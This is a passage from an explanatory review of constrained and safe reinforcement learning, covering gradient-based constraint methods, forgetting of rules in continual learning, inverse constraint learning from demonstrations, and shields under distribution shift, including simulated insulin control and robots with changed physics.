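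Let V be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so the policy complies when V ≤ 0. The algorithm runs the current policy many times and estimates V and its gradient ∇V, which shows how each weight affects the cost. PPO proposes a direction ξ_PPO for the update. RSGF-RL then solves

minimise ‖ξ − ξ_PPO‖² subject to αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

The first term sets how much of the remaining margin the update may use, like α in a control barrier function. The middle term is a linear prediction of the change in cost, as in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The last term discourages updates too large for that prediction to be accurate.

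For example, take a single weight with ∇V = 1 and α = β = 1. If V is −0.2, the policy is within its limit, and ξ can be at most 0.18. A proposal of 0.1 passes unchanged, but a proposal of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18. If V is +0.2, the policy is over its limit, and ξ must be −0.23 or lower, which reduces the cost even if PPO's proposal would increase it. If no direction satisfies the constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

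With perfect estimates and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit never leaves it. With estimates from samples, V can rise above zero, but only by a bounded amount. By the union bound, this guarantee holds across K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the chance of a bad estimate at one update. A squatting experiment in the paper involved about 6,000 updates, so 95% confidence overall would require a δ of about 1 in 120,000.

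The robots were a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk without tilting too far, to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its head and base below 0.2 m. In simulated training, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than plain PPO while walking, and eventually earned a similar reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than a Lagrangian method that earned about the same reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

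The drone had to reach a new target every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. The researchers ran the policies on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

The researchers admit that their experiments do not meet the conditions of their theorems. The step sizes are too large, each update uses too few runs, and PPO's estimates contain errors that they cannot bound tightly. In the crawling task, the limit also changed during training. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

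The published experiment used far fewer runs than the theorem requires. The required number grows with the number of weights, and the squatting network has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient can be as large as 1 and the designer tolerates an error of 0.1, the theorem requires over 800 million runs per update. The experiment used 4,096, each lasting 24 steps, or about half a second of a ten-second episode.

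A further theorem converts the cost limit into an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the humanoid, violations were meant to occur in at most 10% of episodes. But the experiments discounted future costs by 1% per step, which over an episode's 500 steps raises the bound to about 300%, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The evidence for RSGF-RL is therefore its good performance in these experiments. The theorems explain why the method is reasonable, but they do not certify the policies on the robots.

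### Further training without a check

Most learning algorithms have no check on whether an update preserves an earlier rule. Research on *continual learning* has long studied how networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but few experiments have looked at rules. (Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training of language models, a problem that *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses.)

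In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained two simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. After every million training steps, each robot lost one or more legs or got them back, while the speed limit stayed the same.

They used *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a common way of penalising changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

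penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO with EWC retained its ability to run but did not keep to the speed limit, while CPO mostly kept to the limit but lost more of its running ability. A combination called Safe EWC, which also subtracts five points of reward for each unit of cost, ranked between the two in how well it retained what it had learned on the undamaged robot.

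*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eight algorithms and added a robot arm. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug in the way. The table shows the average total cost per visit to a task for six of the algorithms. For the arm, it also shows how often the agent completed its task during training.

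| Algorithm | Cheetah, cost | Ant, cost | Arm, success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% / 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% / 130,253 |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 85% / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 831 | 1,010 | 12% / 55,758 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 577 | 801 | 1% / 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 14% / 25,014 |

EWC did not make PPO reliably safer, because it preserves whatever the agent learned, including unsafe behaviour such as running too fast. A variant that gave less protection to weights associated with violations did not help much either. Its costs were 6,294 for the cheetah, 11,209 for the ant and 126,259 for the arm.

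Coursey and colleagues also tried adding Safe EWC's cost penalty to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that this failed because the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But the results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. Recorded costs are fixed numbers, so adding them to the loss does not change how training updates the weights.

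The clearest sign of a lost rule came from the arm. CPO's cost rose sharply when its task changed from the tap to the button, although the mug and the rule stayed the same, and rose again when it returned to the button later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the rule when the reward changes. Safe EWC showed no such rise, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches for the button has fewer chances to hit the mug. The arm's costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, with standard deviations larger than the average for most of the algorithms.

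The speed-limit tests are harder to interpret. With every algorithm that Coursey and colleagues examined closely, the robot broke the limit more often just after it lost or regained a leg. Forgetting may not be the cause. The same movements have different effects on a damaged robot, so even an unchanged policy could exceed the limit. The tests can also miss forgetting, because a robot that has lost the ability to run will stay under the limit even if learning has erased the rule.

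The study's forgetting score measures lost reward or task success, not lost compliance, so it does not resolve this. A direct measure would compare the violation rate at the end of one visit to a task with the rate at the start of the next visit, before any retraining. For the arm, it would also have to count only attempts in which the arm came near the mug.

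## Learning the rule from examples

All the methods so far start from a written rule, but people often cannot write one. The building managers in the cooling trials, for example, recognised bad situations but had never listed every limit. *Inverse constraint learning* infers the rule from the behaviour of someone who already follows it. The learner is given the reward function and a set of demonstrations, and looks for rewarding routes that the demonstrator could have taken but did not. It then looks for the ban that best explains why the demonstrator avoided them.

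### The likelihood of a ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks a good route. Under this *maximum-entropy* model, the probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z.

Here R(ξ) is the route's return, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator prefers higher returns. Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A ban C removes some routes from this sum and leaves a smaller total, Z(C). The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

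P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

or zero if any demonstration breaks C. Only Z(C) depends on the ban. The most likely ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstrated route.

Suppose a human porter shows the delivery robot the way to the office, and the laboratory door is shut, so nobody can skid inside. The shorter route, through the laboratory, is worth 12 points more than the route round it. With β = 1 and no ban, the porter would be exp(12), or about 163,000, times as likely to go through the laboratory as round it, so a single trip round it is strong evidence of a ban.

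Demonstrations that avoid a region are weaker evidence of a ban when avoiding it doesn't make the route worse. Suppose there are many equally good routes, 40% of them cross the lobby, and none of ten demonstrations does. Without a ban, this would happen with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A ban on the lobby makes each demonstrated route 1/0.6 times as likely, and all ten together about 165 times as likely.

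The 0.6% is the chance of seeing these trips if there is no ban, not the chance that there is no ban. If only one region in a hundred is off limits, the ten trips raise the probability that the lobby is one of them from 1% to about 63%. Scobee and Sastry instead assume that all candidate bans are equally probable initially. Searching many regions also produces false alarms. Among 100 permitted regions that each lie on 20% of the routes, about 11 will go unvisited in ten trips by chance. And if the porter repeats one route out of habit, ten trips provide little more evidence than one.

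The ban with the highest likelihood would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers bans on a single state, action or feature of the environment. It repeatedly adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when another would barely improve the match between predicted and observed routes. The resulting set removes at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, which subtracts a penalty for the size of the set from the likelihood.

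Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward function from people crossing the empty floor, then looked for bans on squares one foot wide. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares because the bans it had already found made visits to them unlikely. It also banned three squares outside the obstacle. In a simulated grid, fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule produced bans that fitted the data very well but were often wrong.

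### What demonstrations cannot reveal

In the simulated grid, the algorithm never found the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly anyone would have made that move even without the ban. The delivery robot could miss a ban in the same way. If the basement lies only on routes 12 moves longer than the best one, each of those routes is about 163,000 times less likely than the best, with or without a ban. The porter's trips would therefore contain no evidence about the basement, and the robot will drive in when a parcel is addressed there.

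The opposite error occurs when the demonstrator has a preference that the reward function leaves out. A porter who dislikes the smell of the canteen and one who must keep out of it may take the same trips. More trips of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. A trip on which going through the canteen would save 50 moves might, because a porter who only disliked the smell would probably go through.

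Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every demonstration to comply. If the porter once steps into the laboratory by mistake, the ban on that spot has a likelihood of zero and the algorithm discards it. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, Luo and colleagues address the ambiguity with VICRL, a method that estimates a probability distribution over candidate constraints instead of choosing one.

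### Moving a learned rule to another robot

A robot that copies the porter's trips to the office does not learn how to reach the clinic. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth describe this limit of imitation in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. By contrast, a learned ban on entering the laboratory can be combined with a reward for reaching any destination, and a robot on wheels can obey it even if it was learned from a person on foot.

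Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated robots. They replaced the list of bans with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output runs from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current ζ, using a Lagrange multiplier.
2. The algorithm compares the agent's runs with the demonstrations and changes ζ in the direction

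average of ∇ log ζ over demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's runs.

The two terms cancel where the agent and the demonstrator behave alike, and ζ falls where only the agent goes. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary. The method does not require the transition probabilities, but its likelihood formula is exact only when actions have predictable results.

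Anwar and colleagues used a four-legged robot called Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point. The hidden rule was not to go more than 3 units backwards. They transferred the learned rule to an Ant with two disabled legs and to Point, a simple robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. They compared it with rules learned by two other methods, a plain classifier and a variant of an imitation algorithm.

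On the original Ant, the imitation variant did as well as the paper's own method. On both new robots, only agents with the ban from the paper's method matched the expert's reward. Agents with the other bans broke no rules but earned less than an agent trained without any rule, because those bans were too broad. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this problem.

The transfer to Point was easier than it looks. Point has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues trained a new version of the ban that used only the Ant's x and y coordinates. This built in the fact that the rule was about position, which was a large part of what the network had to learn. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports another transfer, in which a robot carrying a tray kept to the demonstrated safe behaviour around an unfamiliar T-shaped object.

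### Why a ban depends on the brakes

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learned ban may cover more than the original rule. On the icy dock, a careful demonstrator avoids the drop and also avoids moving in cells 1 and 2, where the robot may be unable to stop. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations fit the original ban and this larger one equally well, and that an idealised version of the learning algorithm recovers the larger one. Control theorists call the states it covers, from which failure is inevitable in the worst case, a *backward reachable tube*.

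This can be useful, because the designer of a shield needs exactly this set and would otherwise have to compute it from a model. But the set depends on how well the demonstrator's robot brakes. For a robot that can stop at once, the learned ban closes off two cells unnecessarily. A robot that may slide three cells is no longer guaranteed to stop in time once it is moving in cell 3, and the learned ban allows it to get there. Anwar and colleagues' test also changed how the robot moves, by disabling an Ant's legs, but a walking robot can probably stop close to a line on the floor, so the test would hardly have shown this problem.

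Transfer also depends on how the algorithm stores the rule. Hugessen and colleagues fold the constraint into the reward, which turns the problem into ordinary reward learning. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraints, and the simpler method performs at least as well as the original.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how much data it takes to learn a reward correction with how much it takes to learn a separate cost. Their upper bound for the separate cost is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. But they prove that a change in the rewards or transition probabilities can cancel a reward correction, while a separate cost preserves safety wherever the critical regions of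 the old and new environments overlap.

In the porter example, a correction of −15 for entering the laboratory explains every ordinary trip, but the reward for delivering an urgent parcel outweighs it, just as it outweighed the hand-set penalty. A learned cost with a limit of zero would keep the robot out even when the parcel is urgent. Learning a correction is therefore reasonable for reproducing behaviour in one place, but a designer who wants to reuse the rule should learn a cost.

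### Mixing obedience with reward

Two papers from 2019 instead describe agents that learn rule-following behaviour without extracting an explicit ban. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues worked with *contextual bandits*, problems in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward, with no later states to consider. Picking one film for each visitor to a film service is an example.

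One agent first learns from a teacher's examples which choices are acceptable. For instance, a parent could show a film service what suits a child. The agent then learns online from rewards, such as the child's ratings. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option at random and picks the option with the highest value. It combines the result with the teacher's guidance, using a weight to set how much the guidance counts.

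In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with many steps. They trained one Pac-Man policy to maximise the score and inferred another from demonstrations that followed a rule. At each move, a contextual bandit, the *orchestrator*, chose which policy to follow, so an observer can see which one the agent was using. But nothing blocks a violation while the agent follows the reward-seeking policy, and the designer again has to weight reward against obedience.

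### SafeQIL and unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that also works without an explicit ban. It trains a network to estimate how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent receives the normal reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it mostly receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of that estimate. The penalty is −0.7 for an estimate of 50% and −4.6 for 1%.

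Training also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one. Otherwise, the value it assigns to a shortcut that no demonstrator used could outweigh the penalty. Because the algorithm evaluates each step separately, an agent that has left familiar states can still gain by returning to them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros used four Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each, a person steered the robot by keyboard through 40 runs without a violation. The table shows average return and cost, and the trained agents' averages are over three random seeds. SAC is a standard learning algorithm without a rule, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations.

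| Task | Human | SAC | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Point Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Car Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Car Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

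SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but no agent came close to the human's record. Only VICRL on Point Circle averaged a cost below the usual limit of 25, and the rule there is only to stay inside a boundary. Papadopoulos and Vouros credit SafeQIL with avoiding VICRL's collapse on Car Button, but SafeQIL's return there was still negative, while the human's was 14.1.

They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time on Point Goal. Without the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average cost was 29.0, and without matching each state to a similar demonstrated one, it was 30.3. Both are lower than the full algorithm's 34.2, though the costs varied far more between seeds and the returns were slightly lower. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence that either part makes the agent safer.

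### Filling in the numbers of a rule

Sometimes the designer knows the form of a rule but not its numbers. In Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, the designer writes a template such as "never go faster than v". The template uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can compare measurements with thresholds. The algorithm then learns the missing numbers and the policy together:

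1. It starts with ten runs labelled safe and ten labelled unsafe, and searches for the numbers that best separate them.
2. An agent trains under the resulting rule with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of zero.
3. An expert labels 50 of the agent's runs, and the process repeats until at least 90% of the new runs are safe (75% in the task with hazards).

Unsafe runs show directly what the rule forbids, which safe demonstrations cannot do. But somebody has to obtain these runs, and the agent commits more violations whenever its current rule is wrong. The table compares average return and cost at the end of training.

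| Task | Unknown numbers | No rule | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 111.3 / 390.3 | 57.0 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 1.4 |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 28.2 / 48.8 | 16.5 / 24.3 | 11.5 / 4.9 |
| Running under a speed limit | 1 | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,115 / 0.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 |

Yifru and Baheri conclude that their method performs much like one that knows the true rule. This is fair for the speed limit, but when the rule had 16 unknown numbers, the cost was five times as high. The learned speed limit was also slightly too high, at 3.35 instead of 3.21, so a robot running at 3.3 would obey the learned rule and break the real one. The learned rule still classified every labelled run in the final check correctly, which means no run in that set had a top speed between the two limits.

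The process took an average of 9, 17 and 6 rounds on the three tasks, or roughly 450, 850 and 300 new labels. In the experiments, a program with access to the true rule supplied these labels. A human expert would make some mistakes, and the results do not show how many the method can tolerate.

### Rules learned from text

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning cost functions from good and bad examples of text, such as a polite answer and an insulting one. In their much simpler experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares, each described by a sentence giving its coordinates, and must avoid a danger square. After 100 rounds of training, a second danger square appears.

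The learned rule estimates how likely each action is to enter a danger square. Training counts every action in a bad run as a violation, even the harmless ones, which may explain why the rule estimated a raised risk for some safe actions. The agent's objective subtracts half the estimated risk from the reward, so the rule acts as a fixed-weight penalty.

Chua and colleagues compared the learned rule with no rule and with a hand-written rule that they updated when the second square appeared. They ran ten trials with a simple table-based agent and ten with DistilBERT, a small language model. A safe success means reaching the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger square.

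| Agent and rule | Violations per episode, before / after | Safe successes, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no rule | 1.76 / 2.59 | 16% / 19% |
| Table, hand-written rule | 1.10 / 1.86 | 21% / 21% |
| Table, learned rule | 0.83 / 1.52 | 21% / 23% |
| DistilBERT, no rule | 1.34 / 2.18 | 30% / 29% |
| DistilBERT, hand-written rule | 0.08 / 0.04 | 90% / 90% |
| DistilBERT, learned rule | 0 / 0 | 20% / 20% |

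Among the table-based agents, the one with the learned rule had the fewest violations both before and after the change, but its violations still rose by 83%, and results varied widely between trials. Both the rule and the policy kept training after the change, using new demonstrations that accounted for the second square. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent relearns a rule, not whether a rule learned in one environment would hold in another.

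With the learned rule, DistilBERT committed no violations, but its success rate was only 20%. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, which fits two trials that always reached the goal and eight that never did. The lack of violations is weak evidence of success, because an agent that never leaves the starting square also commits none. With the hand-written rule, DistilBERT reached the goal safely in 90% of episodes and rarely entered a danger square, so the hand-written rule worked much better than the learned one on this grid.

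## Whether constrained policies keep their rules in new situations

A trained policy can still break its rules when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift* and the resulting loss of compliance the *safety generalisation gap*.

### Why compliance in training may not transfer

A constrained MDP limits the expected cost under one set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the same policy can have a different cost. The original cost is often close to the limit, because a policy that can earn more reward by taking more risk will do so until it reaches the limit. For example, the delivery robot's best mixture of routes had an expected cost of exactly 0.1, which was its limit. If waxing the floor raises the risk of a skid at the open door from 2% to 10%, the expected cost of that mixture rises to about 0.17.

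New conditions can also put the agent in states it never encountered in training. A neural network still produces an action in those states, but training never corrected it for breaking rules there.

### How far the cost can rise

An upper limit on the damage can be calculated when only the transition probabilities change and the policy and costs stay the same. The size of the change is the *total variation distance*, ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new models assign to any set of next states. For the waxed floor, ε is 0.08 at the open door. The calculation uses the largest ε across all states.

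Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s under the old probabilities P, and V′(s) the same under the new probabilities P′. The cost of the current step is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

V′(s) − V(s) = γ Σ [P′(s′|s) − P(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P′(s′|s) [V′(s′) − V(s′)]

If a step costs at most c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max / (1 − γ). The new model shifts at most ε of the probability from cheap states to expensive ones, so the first sum is at most ε · c_max / (1 − γ). The second sum is at most D, the largest difference between V′ and V in any state. Therefore D ≤ γ · ε · c_max / (1 − γ) + γD, which gives

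D ≤ γ · ε · c_max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and c_max = 1, the cost can rise by up to 9.9. A policy that exactly met a limit of 25 could therefore reach 34.9 after a change of a tenth of a percentage point.

This worst case occurs when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot had no cost in training, but in a new building it has a 0.1% chance at each step of getting permanently stuck in a forbidden area, where every step has a cost of 1. Its discounted cost rises from 0 to about 9.0. If it can leave the area after one step, the cost rises to only about 0.1.

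The bound is of little use for larger changes. Once ε is above about 1%, it allows the discounted cost to rise by more than 100, which is the most that cost can be. The waxed floor has an ε of 8%, yet a robot that always takes the way round commits only 0.08 more violations per trip, because it passes the door once. The bound also compares costs from the same starting state, so a robot that starts somewhere unfamiliar may have a high cost even if the transition probabilities have not changed.

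### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

People with diabetes differ in how strongly insulin lowers their blood glucose and how fast they absorb food, and a controller cannot observe either directly. Kwon and colleagues built a simulator in which, every five minutes, an agent recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. The agent receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next planned meal.

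The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one. Each type has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. For each combination of type and age group, eight algorithms each trained on a single patient, in episodes of one simulated day. The researchers then ran the finished policies for seven days on the nine other patients in the group. The policies received no signal that the patient had changed, apart from their usual readings.

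The table shows *time in range* (the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a *risk index* that rises when glucose is too low or too high. FOCOPS and PCPO are related to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost.

| Algorithm | Training patient, time in range / risk | Unseen patients, time in range / risk |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% / 4.1 | 76.7% / 5.7 |
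| CUP | 89.4% / 3.3 | 77.7% / 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% / 3.5 | 75.4% / 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% / 4.1 | 74.5% / 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% / 4.1 | 75.2% / 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% / 4.7 | 74.1% / 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% / 4.8 | 74.4% / 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% / 20.3 | 38.8% / 20.0 |

The targets were a glucose time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both on the training patients and missed both on the unseen ones. Their time in range fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, and CPO's fell by about two and a half hours a day. PCPO did slightly better on the unseen patients, but only because it had never learned to control glucose.

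Training on one patient makes this a hard test. Kwon and colleagues did this because data on real patients are scarce, but a designer with a simulator would normally train on many. The study does not show how much of the gap would remain with more training patients. It also reports clinical outcomes instead of the cost that training limited. The two are correlated, but a time in range of 76.7% does not by itself show that the policy exceeded its cost limit. The results for the training patients also appear to come from seven-day runs, so the gap is probably due to the change of patient, not the longer test.

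### A shield that predicts blood glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the policies. The shield uses a neural network that predicts glucose over the next two hours. The network has learned several patterns of glucose change, and the software finds the mixture of them that best fits each patient's data. The shield can therefore adjust to a new patient while the policy stays the same.

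What it does depends on the current reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours a snack and penalises all insulin doses.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it makes no predictions, because small errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy rates as most probable and combines each with every meal size. It penalises any combination that it predicts would take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold a little under 180.

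The shield's threshold is 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for prediction errors. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours, then an action with a predicted minimum of 80 or more keeps the true value at 70 or above for those two hours, also with probability at least 1 − α.

This guarantee depends on accurate predictions for the new patient, so distribution shift can undermine it too. On held-out days of simulated data, the network's average error was 2.8 mg/dL. In a separate test on unseen patients, it ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1. The average error exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. Fitting the mixture to each patient, instead of using one mixture for everyone with the same type of diabetes, reduced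 the error by only 1% to 10%.

This shield only discourages actions, whereas the shields on the icy dock forbid them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the policy's score for an action, which divides the action's odds by about 150, 22,000 or 3.3 million. If a policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99.9%, the smallest penalty lowers it only to about 87%. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, nor does it cover the policy's less probable doses, which the shield leaves unchecked and which become more likely when the checked ones are penalised.

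Even so, the shield usually helped. The table shows the change in time in range, in percentage points, for the eight algorithms.

| Diabetes type | Average change | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 | −0.2 (CUP) | +8.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 | +2.0 (PCPO) | +14.2 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 | +0.7 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | +11.8 (CRPO) |

Kwon and colleagues give an average of 6.08 points for type 1, which matches their figures only if CUP and PCPO are excluded. The gains of 13 to 14 points that they highlight for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian come from patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, where CPO reached 95% time in range. CRPO's large gain without a pump may rest on a single run, because its reported spread across three random seeds is exactly zero. PCPO stayed below 46% in every group, because a shield that only reweights a policy's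 suggestions can do little to improve a bad policy.

The main tests assumed that patients follow all the advice they receive. When they followed only half of it, time in range with the shield was 77% to 81% for the seven competent controllers, compared with 79% to 86% when they followed all of it.

### Why fixed rules often made control worse

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield of fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield forces a snack and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a dose unless a lot of insulin is still active. The table shows results for unseen patients with type 1 diabetes.

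| Algorithm and measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO, low / high glucose events | 12.4% / 0.3% | 1.8% / 7.1% | 5.5% / 0.2% |
| CPO, risk index | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, low / high glucose events | 13.3% / 2.0% | 3.5% / 14.2% | 4.0% / 2.4% |
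| PPO-Lagrangian, risk index | 5.5 | 9.4 | 3.9 |

The fixed rules worsened the risk index in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. They react to the current glucose reading, but insulin and food take time to act, so blocking insulin now can cause high glucose later. A forced dose may then lower glucose too far, and the snack that follows raises it again.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the rule. In 21 of the 24 combinations, patients had fewer low-glucose events under the fixed rules than under the predictive shield. If the only rule were "keep glucose above 70", the fixed rules would usually be the better shield. They did badly because the aim was to keep glucose within a range, and they mostly protected against low glucose.

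### What changes, and what the agent knows

Besides new patients, studies have tested changes to the physics of a robot's environment, the positions of its obstacles or the limits it must obey. They also differ in how much information the agent receives about the change.

| What changes | In training | In the test | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | One patient per group | Nine other patients | Only its usual readings |
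| Physics | Five parameters, each between 0.3 and 1.7 | Values from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles | Only how the robot has moved |
| Obstacle layout | Goals and obstacles mostly near the centre | Mostly near the edge | Its cost budget, but not the layout |
| Cost budgets | Combinations covered by recorded data | Combinations up to 15% away | The new budgets |

### Changed physics

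In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia between episodes. Two kinds of simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. Training used a cost limit of zero.

The method uses a *function encoder*, which predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of several fixed neural networks. It calculates the weights from the robot's recent movements by least squares, so no network needs retraining. The policy also receives the weights, which summarise the current physics, as extra input.

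When the agent is near a hazard, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a margin from the predicted clearance and picks one of the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the one with the highest score.

The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the bound is the 99th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it has at least a 98% chance of staying within the bound. A sudden change in the physics violates that assumption, so the method adjusts the bound as new errors come in.

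A theorem in the paper limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

δ + u(1 − δ).

Here δ is the failure rate of the predictions, and u accounts for steps on which the shield does not find a safe action. With δ at 2% and u at 5%, the limit is 6.9% of steps. Even if u is zero, the limit allows 20 violating steps in a 1,000-step episode, not far below the usual budget of 25. The theorem establishes only that u is between 0 and 1. At u = 1 the limit is 100%, so the theorem gives no protection until someone shows that u is small.

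The experiments compared the method with six existing algorithms, which received the true physical parameters as input. The full method combined high returns with low violation rates on all four tasks. CPO and Sauté RL also broke the rules rarely but had lower returns, and the other algorithms varied widely. The violation rates in this comparison appear only in graphs, so it is hard to say how large the differences are. The shield made a full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

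Giving the older algorithms the parameters was evidently not enough. A network trained only on friction values up to 1.7 was not trained to handle a value of 2.5. But the new method also had a shield and an extra safety term in training, and the main comparison does not include the same shield with fixed physics, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from adapting.

### Obstacles in new places

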